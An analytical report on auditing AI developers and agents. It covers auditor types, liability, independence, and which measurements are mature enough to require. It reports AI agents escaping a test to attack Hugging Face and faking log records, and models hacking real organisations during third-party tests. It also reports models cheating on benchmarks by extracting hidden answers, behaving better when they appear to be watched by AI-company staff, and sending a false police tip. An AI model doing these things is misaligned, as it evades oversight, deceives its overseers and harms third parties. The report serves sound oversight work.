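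Agents were back on the internet the next day, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI did not link its agents to the attack until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs, and the company concedes that some of them could have led to an earlier response.

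OpenAI's design had separate environments, a monitoring tool and responders on call, and its weaknesses were in how these worked together. An auditor who had only read OpenAI's documents before the incident could have found the design sensible.

| Control | What a document could show | What the auditor would have had to test |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | The environments have no direct route to the internet | Whether an agent could get out indirectly, through a service the environments shared |
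| Monitoring | A security tool raises alerts | Whether anyone was watching the agents' reasoning and actions in research tests, as well as in products |
| Escalation | Staff are on call | Whether they knew when to stop a test, could do it quickly and told the right leaders |
| Restart | Staff fix problems before work resumes | Who decided it was safe to resume on 7 July, and whether that person knew about the notes |

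OpenAI reports that, on 5 and 6 July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not understand the significance of the agents' communication. Other staff had seen signs of it in May. An auditor might have found that gap by interviewing staff in several departments, but would not have found it by reading the response plan.

A documents-only audit would also have missed a problem with the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%), some of which may have been impossible. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their notes. Agents that could not succeed honestly kept looking for ways to cheat. An auditor checking whether the company's own evaluations were sound would have had a reason to ask what agents did when a task had no solution.

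It is much less certain that an audit would have prevented the attack. The agents used previously unknown software flaws that a human tester might not have found. A yearly audit that ended in March would have come before the first note. An AAL-1 audit of a public model would not have covered the research prototype. An auditor with AAL-3's continuous access would have had the best chance, because it could have followed up the signs in May and June. But an AAL-2 auditor could have found the gaps in monitoring and escalation if its sample had included research tests.

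OpenAI has since set targets that an auditor could use as criteria. It wants its new monitors, which scan agents' reasoning for signs of misconduct, to notify staff within 30 minutes. Staff are expected to pause the work if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. OpenAI estimates in hindsight that this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. An auditor could test the staff's response directly by planting fake alerts at random times. If staff handled all 20 of 20 fake alerts correctly, the failure rate could still be as high as 14%, so a few drills a year would not be enough.

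OpenAI invited outside investigators after the attack. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. Two of the investigators work at METR and one at Redwood Research, both AI safety groups. They spent six days at OpenAI, read about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning with the help of AI, and spoke to nine researchers in depth. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000.

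The investigators had unusually generous access, but they did not audit OpenAI's controls. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI restricted the period under review. The agreed scope also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage and its plans to fix the problems. The investigators did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication, so the account of the June alert and the July restart comes from OpenAI alone.

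The investigators also ran into practical problems that any auditor of AI agents will face. The records were so long that the investigators had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They caught it making mistakes and could not rule out that it had misled them. To check whether their records were complete, they traced 100 random messages back to the agents that had sent them, and estimated that they had a little over 90% of the relevant activity.

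Agents had faked small parts of more than 7% of those records, apparently as experiments. OpenAI reports that the tampering it observed did not affect the logs that its monitors read. An auditor would want to confirm that against logs that agents cannot change, because evidence that a control worked all year is weak if the system under audit can edit it.

Wijk and colleagues also acknowledge that OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report except the basic terms of the engagement. They knew that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators in, and they say this influenced some of their drafting and editing decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. An auditor with a legal right to see the records would not need developers to invite it in.

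## Which firms could do the work, and what each can sign

Few firms have all the skills these audits need. Accountants can sample a year of records and sign a conclusion that others may rely on, but most could not tell whether a model was hiding its abilities. Specialist evaluators know how to look for that, but they need no professional licence and seldom test whether a company's controls worked all year. The table compares six kinds of provider as of December 2026.

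| Provider | Licence or accreditation | What it can sign today | Skill it lacks | If it is wrong | Usual conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting firms | A professional licence, with outside review of the firm's work | An attestation, with limited or reasonable assurance, on a company's claim about its controls | Testing how models behave | Negligence claims, usually capped by contract; loss of licence | The client pays, and may also buy consulting |
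| Management-system certifiers (BSI, Schellman, LRQA) | National accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001, where the certifier has obtained it | A certificate that the company's management system conforms | Judging whether a safeguard is strong enough | Contract claims; loss of accreditation | The client pays and can move to an easier certifier |
| Product-testing laboratories (UL Solutions) | Accreditation for named tests, mostly outside AI | A test result, or a product certificate where a standard exists | Testing open-ended behaviour | Contract or negligence claims; loss of accreditation | The manufacturer pays and brings repeat business |
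| Specialist evaluators (METR, Apollo Research, Transluce, Irregular) | None for auditing AI | A report of tests, or a reasoned view of a risk | Formal audit procedure, and testing controls over a whole period | Mostly loss of reputation; little money to pay damages | Developers control access and sometimes pay |
| Insurers' engineers and specialist underwriters | The insurer's licence to sell insurance | A risk survey for the insurer, and an offer of cover | Enough loss data, and knowledge of frontier models | The insurer pays the claims | Wanting to win the customer |
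| Government institutes | A public mandate | Test findings, but no certificate | Staff and speed, and experience of company controls | Political criticism; lawsuits rarely succeed | The same government may want its AI industry to grow |

The liability column matters to underwriters because an insurer that is not the accounting firm's client may be unable to recover damages for a careless opinion. The client can sue, though the contract often caps the damages. In many American states, an outsider can recover for an accountant's ordinary negligence only in limited circumstances, such as when the accountant knew that the outsider would rely on the report. An insurer should therefore have the firm name it as an intended user before the work starts.

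An evaluator's expected legal losses can exceed its fee. Suppose it charges $500,000 to assess a frontier model and has a 0.1% chance of losing a $1 billion lawsuit. Its expected loss is $1 million, twice the fee, so it would be sensible to refuse the job. Brundage and colleagues worry that auditors will turn down the riskiest systems for this reason. They propose legal protection for auditors who follow established good practice, but warn against leaving neither the developer nor the auditor liable.

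Government institutes in Britain and the United States already test some models before release. They do not depend on fees, but they have no legal power of entry, so they need the developer's permission. Brundage and his co-authors doubt that governments can recruit enough experts or keep pace with the industry, and they do not want one institution to control all AI oversight. They propose that private firms carry out the audits and that governments set minimum requirements and punish negligence.

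### What an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor looks at

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers how a company manages its AI. The certifier checks that the company assesses its risks and acts on the results, but does not have to prompt the model.

Suppose two refund vendors each test their agent every month with 500 attempts to trick it. One agent resists 99% of the attempts and the other resists 80%, so the second is tricked twenty times as often. The second vendor records the poor result, puts someone in charge of fixing it and sets a target of 90% by the summer. Both vendors can be certified, because the standard sets no minimum.

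An underwriter can take the certificate as some evidence that the vendor will notice and respond to failures, but can't use it to estimate how often they will happen. The same is true of a frontier developer's certificate, which may also cover only some of the developer's products.

### Why an evaluator's report is not an assurance opinion

An accountant's opinion is based on named criteria, enough evidence for the stated level of assurance, and professional rules on ethics and quality control. An evaluator can leave out any of these. If Apollo Research found that a model deceived its users in 3 of 200 test scenarios, that measurement would not show whether three failures were acceptable or whether the developer had described the model fairly.

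METR's reviews of Anthropic come closer, because METR started from a written claim and stated whether it agreed. But it relied on its own expert judgement, not on criteria that another reviewer could apply in the same way, and it did not test whether Anthropic's controls had worked throughout a period.

An assurance opinion can still be less useful than a weaker conclusion about a more important question. An accountant might conclude with reasonable assurance that a monitor ran every day in 2026, while METR could conclude, with less confidence, whether the monitor would catch a model that was trying to avoid it.

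Some tests also go wrong in ways an accountant would be unlikely to notice. In August 2026 Transluce gave models the same tasks while changing whom they appeared to be talking to. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the models tended to answer more cautiously and reason at greater length when the user appeared to be an employee of an AI company. The effects were small on average, but newer models' written reasoning no longer shows that they have recognised the person. An accountant who reran a developer's tests from a staff account could repeat every step correctly and still see better behaviour than customers do.

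Desai, the Schellman chief executive, makes a similar point in her November article about the White House accord. She writes that technical evaluators understand models and attacks, while assurance professionals know how to examine governance, controls and evidence, and that neither background qualifies someone to assess everything. She wants assessors to disclose commercial relationships before work begins, use defined criteria and submit to independent quality review. She also questions the objectivity of any evaluator that helped design the controls.

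Her rules would suit established audit firms such as her own, which already have the required procedures, while METR would have to build many of them from scratch. Her argument is still sound, but it also applies to the established firms, which can have decades of experience with independence rules and still be new to testing frontier models.

The accountants' institute AICPA and AIUC have started to combine the two skills for companies that sell or deploy AI agents. Their joint offering, which Desai calls promising, pairs AIUC-1 certification with a SOC 2 examination, in which an accountant attests to controls over matters such as security and privacy.

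### One engagement, three firms

Suppose good evidence would save the refund vendor about $77,000 in premium, as in the earlier example. The vendor hires an accounting firm for $40,000 to lead the work, a laboratory for $15,000 to test the agent's behaviour, and a security firm for $15,000 to check who can get into the system. These assumed fees total $70,000, so the audit would just pay for itself in the first year.

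The accounting firm takes all 3,100 refunds above $200 from the vendor's bank records for January to June and finds an approval for each. The vendor switched to a new underlying model on 1 April, so the laboratory tests that version. The security firm discovers that two former employees could still change the $200 threshold, but confirms that they could not edit the change log. The accountants then search the log.

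| Statement in the report | Who answers for it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A person approved every refund above $200 from January to June | Accounting firm, with reasonable assurance | Bank payments matched to approvals |
| The agent in use since April resisted 480 of 500 attempts to trick it | Laboratory, as a test result | Attempts on a copy of that version |
| Two former employees could have changed the threshold | Security firm, as a finding | Attempts to use their old accounts |
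| Nobody changed the threshold during the period | Accounting firm, with reasonable assurance | The change log, and the security firm's check of who could edit it |
| How the agent responded to attacks before April | Nobody | None |
| Whether the underlying model could help someone build a weapon | Nobody | None; this needs an audit of the frontier developer |

The underwriter can use the last two rows to write exclusions. It can also make removing the old accounts a condition of cover.

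The accounting firm's conclusion about the threshold depends partly on the security firm's work. Under ISAE 3000, accountants who use an outside expert must consider whether the expert is competent and objective, and mentioning the expert in their report doesn't reduce their responsibility. The accounting firm therefore still answers for the conclusion if the security firm was wrong about the log. The accountants give no opinion on the laboratory's result, which they have only attached to their report.

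Brundage and his co-authors would go further and make a lead auditor responsible for the whole audit, including work by subcontractors. An insurer would like that, since it would have one firm to pursue if anything went wrong. But few accounting firms would sign off on a test of model behaviour that they weren't able to judge. Until some firms can judge both the tests and the rest of the audit, it is more honest for each firm to sign its own conclusions. AIUC-1 already separates testing from auditing.

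If each contract capped damages at the firm's fee, the three firms together would owe at most $70,000 for a $5 million loss, or 1.4%. Partnership on AI's *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers* recommends that professional bodies require assurers to carry indemnity insurance, if insurers are ready to offer it. This insurance pays when a professional's mistake harms someone, but it would help only if contracts also allowed claims larger than the fee.

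### Who pays, and who grants access

Financial auditors commonly treat a client that supplies more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees as a threat to the firm's independence. Brundage et al. suspect that these limits are too strict for frontier AI because there are so few clients. Six companies have signed the White House accord, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026): SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. An auditor that earned equal fees from all six and had no other clients would get 16.7% of its fees from each, which exceeds both limits.

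A large firm can avoid this problem. Anthropic is paying Accenture, a consulting company, to have staff from its AI business test safeguards from inside Anthropic, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Accenture earns tens of billions of dollars a year, so it could survive without Anthropic's fees, though it may still want more of Anthropic's business. Anthropic says the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Experiments with auditors' pay in other industries suggest the source of the money could matter a great deal.

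Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, points out that OpenAI gave the Hugging Face investigators free use of its models. That use was worth less than 1% of the $71 million in commitments that METR had raised over the previous six months. The bigger threat to METR's independence is that a developer could refuse to give it access again.

Anthropic has tried to limit its own power to do this. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that the six researchers got company laptops, office space and the internal tools that Anthropic's risk teams use. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or details of how the models are built.

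Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can demand redactions in narrow, predefined categories, and METR may publicly dispute them as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material. METR is the only evaluator with such broad access. The biosecurity group SecureBio works at the lowest of Anthropic's three access levels and needs approval before it publishes. An insurer should ask which level an evaluator had, because a critical report from the lowest level might never be published.

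Close contact can make auditors less critical. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors with a desk and a badge befriend the staff and then find it hard to criticise the company. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law, called the arrangement a recipe for "cultural capture." But Chiodo also thinks auditors need access to people more than to documents, so keeping them off site isn't a good answer. Rotating the auditors and having a colleague who never worked on site review their conclusions would reduce the risk.

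Employees also have to feel free to talk to the auditor. CNBC reports that OpenAI dismissed three people in the autumn, and that two of them believe the reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says they broke its rules on sensitive information. Whoever is right, an audit contract should specify what staff may say to the auditor and protect them when they say it.

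*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports a different criticism, that some evaluators are too close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and in which many people fear an AI catastrophe. Such a bias would push evaluators towards harsher conclusions, the opposite of the effect of depending on developers. METR agreed that Anthropic's sabotage risk was very low, which is some evidence against the criticism. Auditors should still disclose such ties, as they would a financial interest.

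### When the tester loses control of the test

Irregular, an Israeli start-up, tests how well frontier models can hack. In May 2026 some of its tests gave models access to the live internet by mistake, and models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into real organisations' systems. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular has confirmed that all four companies disclosed the same problem. These incidents were separate from the attack on Hugging Face, which began in a test run by OpenAI itself.

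OpenAI and Anthropic both cited a misunderstanding with Irregular over internet access. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, accepts that his company made an error but says the models made things worse by acting in powerful and unexpected ways. The developers shared responsibility, because each could have checked what its model was able to reach before the test began.

Irregular has about 45 employees and has raised roughly $80 million, according to *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?* in The Indian Express. One mistake at this supplier affected four of the largest developers. An insurer that covered all four might have expected their losses to be independent, but could have received four claims from that one mistake.

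The public learned about the problem slowly. Irregular told the developers in late July, about two months after the tests, and the developers disclosed their incidents separately over seven weeks. In August, Irregular would not say whether the problem had affected other clients (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). The Record reported that Irregular later published its main findings but did not give the total number of incidents.

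In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular attributes most of the issues to its controls on internet access and promises new procedures. It argues that some tests need controlled access because real attackers use the internet, so cutting models off entirely would make the results less realistic. This argument is reasonable, but testers who allow access are also responsible for containing the models.

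Ordinary laboratory accreditation would probably not have been enough. ISO/IEC 17025 requires suitable facilities mainly so that the results are valid, and Irregular could have measured a model's hacking ability accurately while the model was damaging someone else's computers. An accreditor of AI testers should also confirm that:

- someone who did not build the test environment checks what it can reach before each test;
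- staff watch the test and have the authority to stop it;
- the tester has a deadline for telling every client, and anyone whose systems a model has entered;
- the tester gives the accreditor a full count of its incidents.

Evaluators' security also matters because they hold developers' secrets. METR has disclosed two cyber incidents from the first half of 2026. In one, an attacker used up $600,000 worth of METR's credits for running AI models, according to SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation. METR now has laptops that connect to Anthropic's internal tools, so an attacker would have much more to gain from another break-in.

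### Who checks the auditors

National accreditation is the closest existing option for vetting AI testers. UKAS and ANAB already examine certifiers' procedures and watch some of their auditors at work, and they could do the same for AI testers fairly quickly if someone wrote down the requirements. But accreditors mainly assess whether a firm is able to do good work, and a capable firm can still be lenient with an important client.

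Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after the collapse of the energy company Enron, to oversee the auditors of companies listed in the United States. Its inspectors review the files of completed audits, and the board can fine a firm or bar it from auditing those companies. It does not inspect attestations about AI controls, so an accounting firm's registration with the PCAOB is not evidence that anyone has reviewed its AI work.

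Brundage and his co-authors want a similar body for AI. It would be a private non-profit, so that it could pay more than the government does, but a government would approve its standards. It could accredit auditors, revoke their accreditation, and have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. To keep any one country or industry from controlling it, several governments would appoint board members, many of them from outside both AI and auditing.

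Such a body would need legislation and money. The PCAOB spreads most of its costs over thousands of listed companies, whereas an AI board would have only a few frontier developers to charge, unless it also oversaw the auditors of businesses that deploy AI. The board would also need to read auditors' files, which contain the developers' secrets. Partnership on AI suggests that assurers include a term in their client agreements that lets a professional body see client information when it reviews an assurer's work.

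State registration is the weakest of these checks, because California will not examine auditors before it lists them.

Insurers that cover businesses deploying agents can have audits repeated without waiting for any of this. Suppose an insurer has 100 policyholders with audits like the refund vendor's, and pays other firms $70,000 each to repeat five of them every year. That costs $3,500 per policy, less than 5% of a $77,000 premium. If one audit in ten is seriously deficient and a repeat always reveals it, the insurer has a 41% chance of finding at least one in the first year (1 − 0.9⁵) and a 79% chance within three years (1 − 0.9¹⁵). Auditors would also know that someone might repeat their work. Repeat audits wouldn't be practical for frontier developers, because a single thorough audit costs at least $1 million and the developer would have to admit a second team.

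### How many qualified people there are

Far fewer firms in Britain could have signed an independent conclusion in 2024 than were selling AI assurance. *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), a report from the UK's technology department, DSIT, estimated that 524 firms sold AI assurance products or services there and employed 12,572 people. But 225 of those firms were AI developers, and only 84 specialised in assurance. Many of the services were advice, training or software, and no certification scheme for AI assurance was fully active in Britain at the time.

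The number of specialised firms had grown from 17 in a 2023 study to 84, but many were still learning how to do the work. In *Where are we now with AI assurance?* (2025), an article from ICAEW, the English accountants' institute, the consultant Tim Gordon guessed that more assurers were trying to work out how to assure AI tools than were doing it.

Frontier auditing has far fewer people. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, and Vals AI, a start-up that measures how models perform on professional tasks, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026, CNBC reports. METR has placed six people at Anthropic, and doing the same at all six companies that signed the accord would take 36 of its staff. METR has also agreed to carry out two assessments at OpenAI, according to ITPro.

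The main constraint may be finding people with the right mix of skills, rather than money. METR has $71 million in recent commitments, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the team that developed the model, because otherwise nobody can check that role's work. This rule is demanding, but it explains why hiring more accountants would not solve the shortage.

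In *Going pro?*, a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) interviewed 15 assurance professionals and other experts. The interviewees broadly agreed that auditors need technical knowledge, legal fluency and experience in managing risk. They disagreed about how much of each an auditor needs and who should certify it, and some feared that certification would not improve the work. Fifteen interviews can't show how common these views are, but they suggest that a single "AI auditor" qualification would be premature.

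Groves and colleagues recommend separate certification tracks for different specialisms. Brundage and his co-authors propose a similar plan in which auditors earn a basic qualification and add endorsements in fields such as biosecurity or information security. A biosecurity expert would then not have to learn how to audit refund records. Partnership on AI adds a public register of members, regular competence checks, a complaints procedure and published disciplinary decisions, which employers and insurers would need once auditors are certified.

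Universities may be the quickest source of new auditors. Brundage and his co-authors suggest training professors and graduate students, many of whom already have the technical skills and could use the extra income. People without a qualification could still do technical analysis on an audit that someone else led. But a doctoral student who tests a developer's model may want a job at that developer a few months later, and California's rules for registered auditors would allow the student to take one.

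## Which measurements are mature enough to require

Even well-qualified auditors can reach the wrong conclusion if they rely on a poor test. Before a legislature or an insurer requires a measurement, it should check six things:

1. The measurement has a defined quantity, so two people who read the definition would count the same events.
2. It has construct validity, meaning that it measures the property people care about.
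3. Independent laboratories that test the same system get similar results.
4. The result comes with its uncertainty, or at least with the number of trials and failures.
5. A company can't easily improve its score without improving its system.
6. The pass mark has a justification, such as the error rate of the staff who used to do the job.

Few published tests of AI would meet all six. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks (sets of test tasks with a scoring rule) from leading research conferences up to 2024. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. About 78% defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, and just over half of the papers gave any evidence of construct validity. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because pairs of reviewers who read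 the same papers agreed only moderately. The review covered research benchmarks rather than audits, but auditors borrow many of their tests from research.

The grades below are judgements about typical practice in December 2026. A carefully designed test could earn a better one.

| Measure | Defined quantity | Construct validity | Laboratories agree | Uncertainty stated | Hard to game | Justified pass mark |
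|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security and access controls | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| Logging and incident reporting | Mostly | Yes | Mostly | Partly | Partly | Yes, for deadlines |
| Error rate on a defined task | Yes | Yes, on real cases | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes, task by task |
| Resistance to known attacks | Yes, for a fixed list | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Only for fixed faults |
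| Selection-rate ratio between groups | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | By convention |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| Deception, or acting outside authority | No | No | Not shown | Partly | No | No |
| Estimates of catastrophic risk | Partly | No | No | No | No | No |

### Security controls and incident reports

Access controls are the most ready to be required because auditors can check them with yes-or-no tests. For example, two auditors who test whether a former employee's account still works will get the same answer. It is also easy to justify requiring that no former employee's account works, because one would be enough to change the refund vendor's $200 threshold.

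A company can pass every required check and still be open to an attack that the checks don't cover. OpenAI's agents used previously unknown software flaws in July. A law should therefore require named controls rather than ask auditors to certify that a company is "secure".

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, published on 16 October 2026, gives frontier developers a starting list of ten voluntary practices for handling incidents while training and testing AI agents. It calls AI "super intelligence", or SI, a term that an executive order now requires in many federal documents, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the practices include giving agents the least access they need, running them on infrastructure that staff use only once, and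 sending their traffic through a monitored gateway that allows only listed addresses. An auditor can test each of these by trying to get around it.

Incident reporting is slightly less mature because people disagree about what an incident is. The three agencies define an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise its operator's limits. They don't say how large an action must be to count as significant. They also exclude actions that an outsider tricked the agent into taking, so a fraudster who talked the refund agent into paying $5,000 would not have caused a control incident. An insurer covering the vendor would need a broader definition.

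These definitions affect the count. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga writes that four frontier developers disclosed roughly 30 incidents between July and October, while his own tally is over 80. He has a commercial reason to emphasise the danger, but part of the gap could come from different counting rules.

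Deadlines are easier to define than incidents. The same article reports that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach, and that one of Anthropic's models sent the Philadelphia police a false tip that went undetected for 72 days. A deadline that starts when the company discovers an incident would not have helped with the false tip. Companies should therefore also have to report how long they took to notice each incident.

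A law could already require companies to keep logs where agents can't alter them, store them for a fixed period and report incidents by a deadline. It should leave the log format open because the technical details are still changing. NIST plans to update its general incident-response guidance and may also update its log-management guidance, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) also lists monitoring and evidence collection as areas for future work.

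### Error rates on a defined task

An error rate makes a good requirement when the task is narrow and someone can tell a right answer from a wrong one. Suppose the refund vendor randomly samples 2,000 of its agent's refunds, and staff find that 10 went to the wrong customer or were for the wrong amount. The measured error rate is 0.5%, and the true rate is probably between 0.3% and 0.9%. If the people who previously handled refunds made mistakes in 1% of cases, the vendor can justify 1% as a pass mark, and its agent passes even if its true rate is 0.9%.

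The vendor can sample the agent's real work, which most benchmarks can't do. Bean and colleagues found that fewer than 10% of benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is hard to ensure that test results reveal much about a model outside the test's specific settings. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, adds that results vary more as testers move from a single model to a whole system or a group of agents.

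Someone also has to check that a benchmark scores answers correctly. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that developers widely used to show how well their models write software. A model gets credit for a problem if its code passes hidden tests. Three engineers reviewed each problem before OpenAI released the set in 2024, but many faults remained.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of its models did not solve consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4% had serious faults, such as tests that required a function name the instructions never mentioned. These roughly 82 faulty problems make up 16% of the full set, so a model that could not pass them would score at most about 84%, compared with the best published score of 80.9%.

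The audit also checked whether three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had been trained on any of the problems or solutions, and found that all three had. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. A pass mark of 90% would have failed a capable model that had not been trained on the answers and passed one that had memorised enough of them.

OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an AI-assisted review judged 200 of the tasks broken, while human engineers judged 249 broken. The best model passed 587 tasks, but only 531 were sound by the AI-assisted count and 482 by the engineers' count, so it must have passed at least 56 broken tasks, or at least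 105 if the engineers were right.

Some of those tasks had tests too lax to catch an incomplete fix. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories.

OpenAI has some interest in blaming a test for its models' failures, but it published examples of SWE-bench Verified's faults that anyone can check, and the lax tests in SWE-bench Pro made its models look better.

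### What no failures in 5,000 tests proves

Serious failures may be too rare to show up in a test at all. Suppose the refund agent handles 5,000 test conversations without making an improper refund. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this clean result is (1 − *p*)^5,000. To find the highest failure rate that would still give a clean result 5% of the time, solve

(1 − *p*)^5,000 = 0.05.

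This gives *p* ≈ 0.0006, so the vendor can be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 0.06%. That allows up to about 600 failures in a million uses. The vendor would need about three million clean tests to show, with the same confidence, that the agent fails no more than once in a million uses.

The calculation assumes that the tests are independent of one another and representative of real use. Accuracy on a fixed set of questions can differ from accuracy across the wider population of similar questions, according to February 2026 NIST guidance summarised in Jamison (2026), *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations*. The refund agent has a perfect score on its fixed set of 5,000, but the 0.06% limit concerns the wider population, so it holds only if the test conversations are a random sample of that population.

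Adversarial test sets usually break both assumptions. Testers often write one promising attack and then produce many variations of it. Suppose the 5,000 tests are 50 versions each of 100 attacks. If all versions of an attack succeed or fail together, the vendor has in effect run only 100 tests. The limit on the failure rate rises to about 3%, or 30,000 failures in a million uses.

Testers also tend to use attacks they know rather than a random sample, while a criminal may find a new one and can keep trying. If the agent resists 99.9% of attempts, a fraudster who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. But most customers aren't criminals, so a test set of only attacks can greatly overstate how often the agent fails in ordinary use.

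A score against known attacks is still useful for finding weaknesses. NIST (2026) published a draft on 9 November that gives common names to attacks on AI agents and the defences against them, which should help laboratories test the same categories. The bigger problem is that a vendor that knows the test can block the exact wording of an attack while its system remains vulnerable to a paraphrase. In July, NIST launched a programme that tests models on data it keeps secret, and insurers' testers could do the same.

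Insurers can reasonably set a pass mark for attacks the vendor claims to have fixed, since none of those should work again. For other attacks, they should ask for the number of attempts and successes in each category. Quarterly tests such as AIUC-1's could supply these counts.

### Selection rates in hiring

Some businesses use AI to screen job applicants. Suppose a screening tool advances 30% of women and 45% of men. The ratio between the groups is

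0.30 ÷ 0.45 ≈ 0.67.

Under guidelines that US federal agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below four-fifths generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that the process disadvantages a group. The tool's ratio is below that threshold. Two auditors with the same records would calculate the same ratio, so this is one of the easiest AI measurements to repeat.

The four-fifths mark is only a rule of thumb. With 20 applicants in each group, the same rates would mean the tool advanced 6 women and 9 men, a difference that chance could easily produce. With 2,000 in each group, chance would not be a plausible explanation. The ratio can also obscure a large difference in rejection rates. If a tool advances 90% of women and 98% of men, the ratio is 0.92, well above four-fifths, even though the tool rejects women five times as often as men.

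An employer could game the measure by advancing more women to a first interview and rejecting them afterwards. The ratio also can't show whether the tool picks good employees, or whether a difference between groups has a legitimate job-related reason. A result below 0.8 should therefore require an explanation from the employer, but shouldn't settle whether the tool is unfair. New York City requires many employers that use automated hiring tools to publish these ratios, but sets no minimum.

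### Tests of dangerous capabilities

Capability tests are meant to establish what a model could do, such as break into a network or help someone build a biological weapon. The result can depend heavily on the harness, the software that gives the model its tasks and manages its memory.

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got very different scores under two harnesses on the same day on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions. The games don't test anything dangerous, but the choice of harness affects scores in the same way on tests that do. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for both harnesses at several levels of reasoning effort.

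| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The standard harness gives every developer's model the same simple interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The other harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between steps and compresses long conversations. Astra did better in that harness with no reasoning effort than in the standard one at maximum effort. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported a similar effect in July for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

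Both of Astra's scores are valid, but for different purposes. Auditors need a common harness to compare developers, but to find out how dangerous a model could be, they need the best harness an attacker might build, because a weak one could make a dangerous model look safe. If a law had set a limit of 80% on this test, Astra would have exceeded it with one harness but not the other.

Readers can easily miss that two scores came from different harnesses. The technology news site TNW reports in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that many people compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the standard harness. TNW admits it made the same mistake.

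The way testers treat cheating can matter just as much. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same kind of harness. On one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

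| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, and 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three results robust. According to The Decoder, only five of METR's 228 tasks were designed to take 16 hours or more, so the test provides little evidence about longer tasks.

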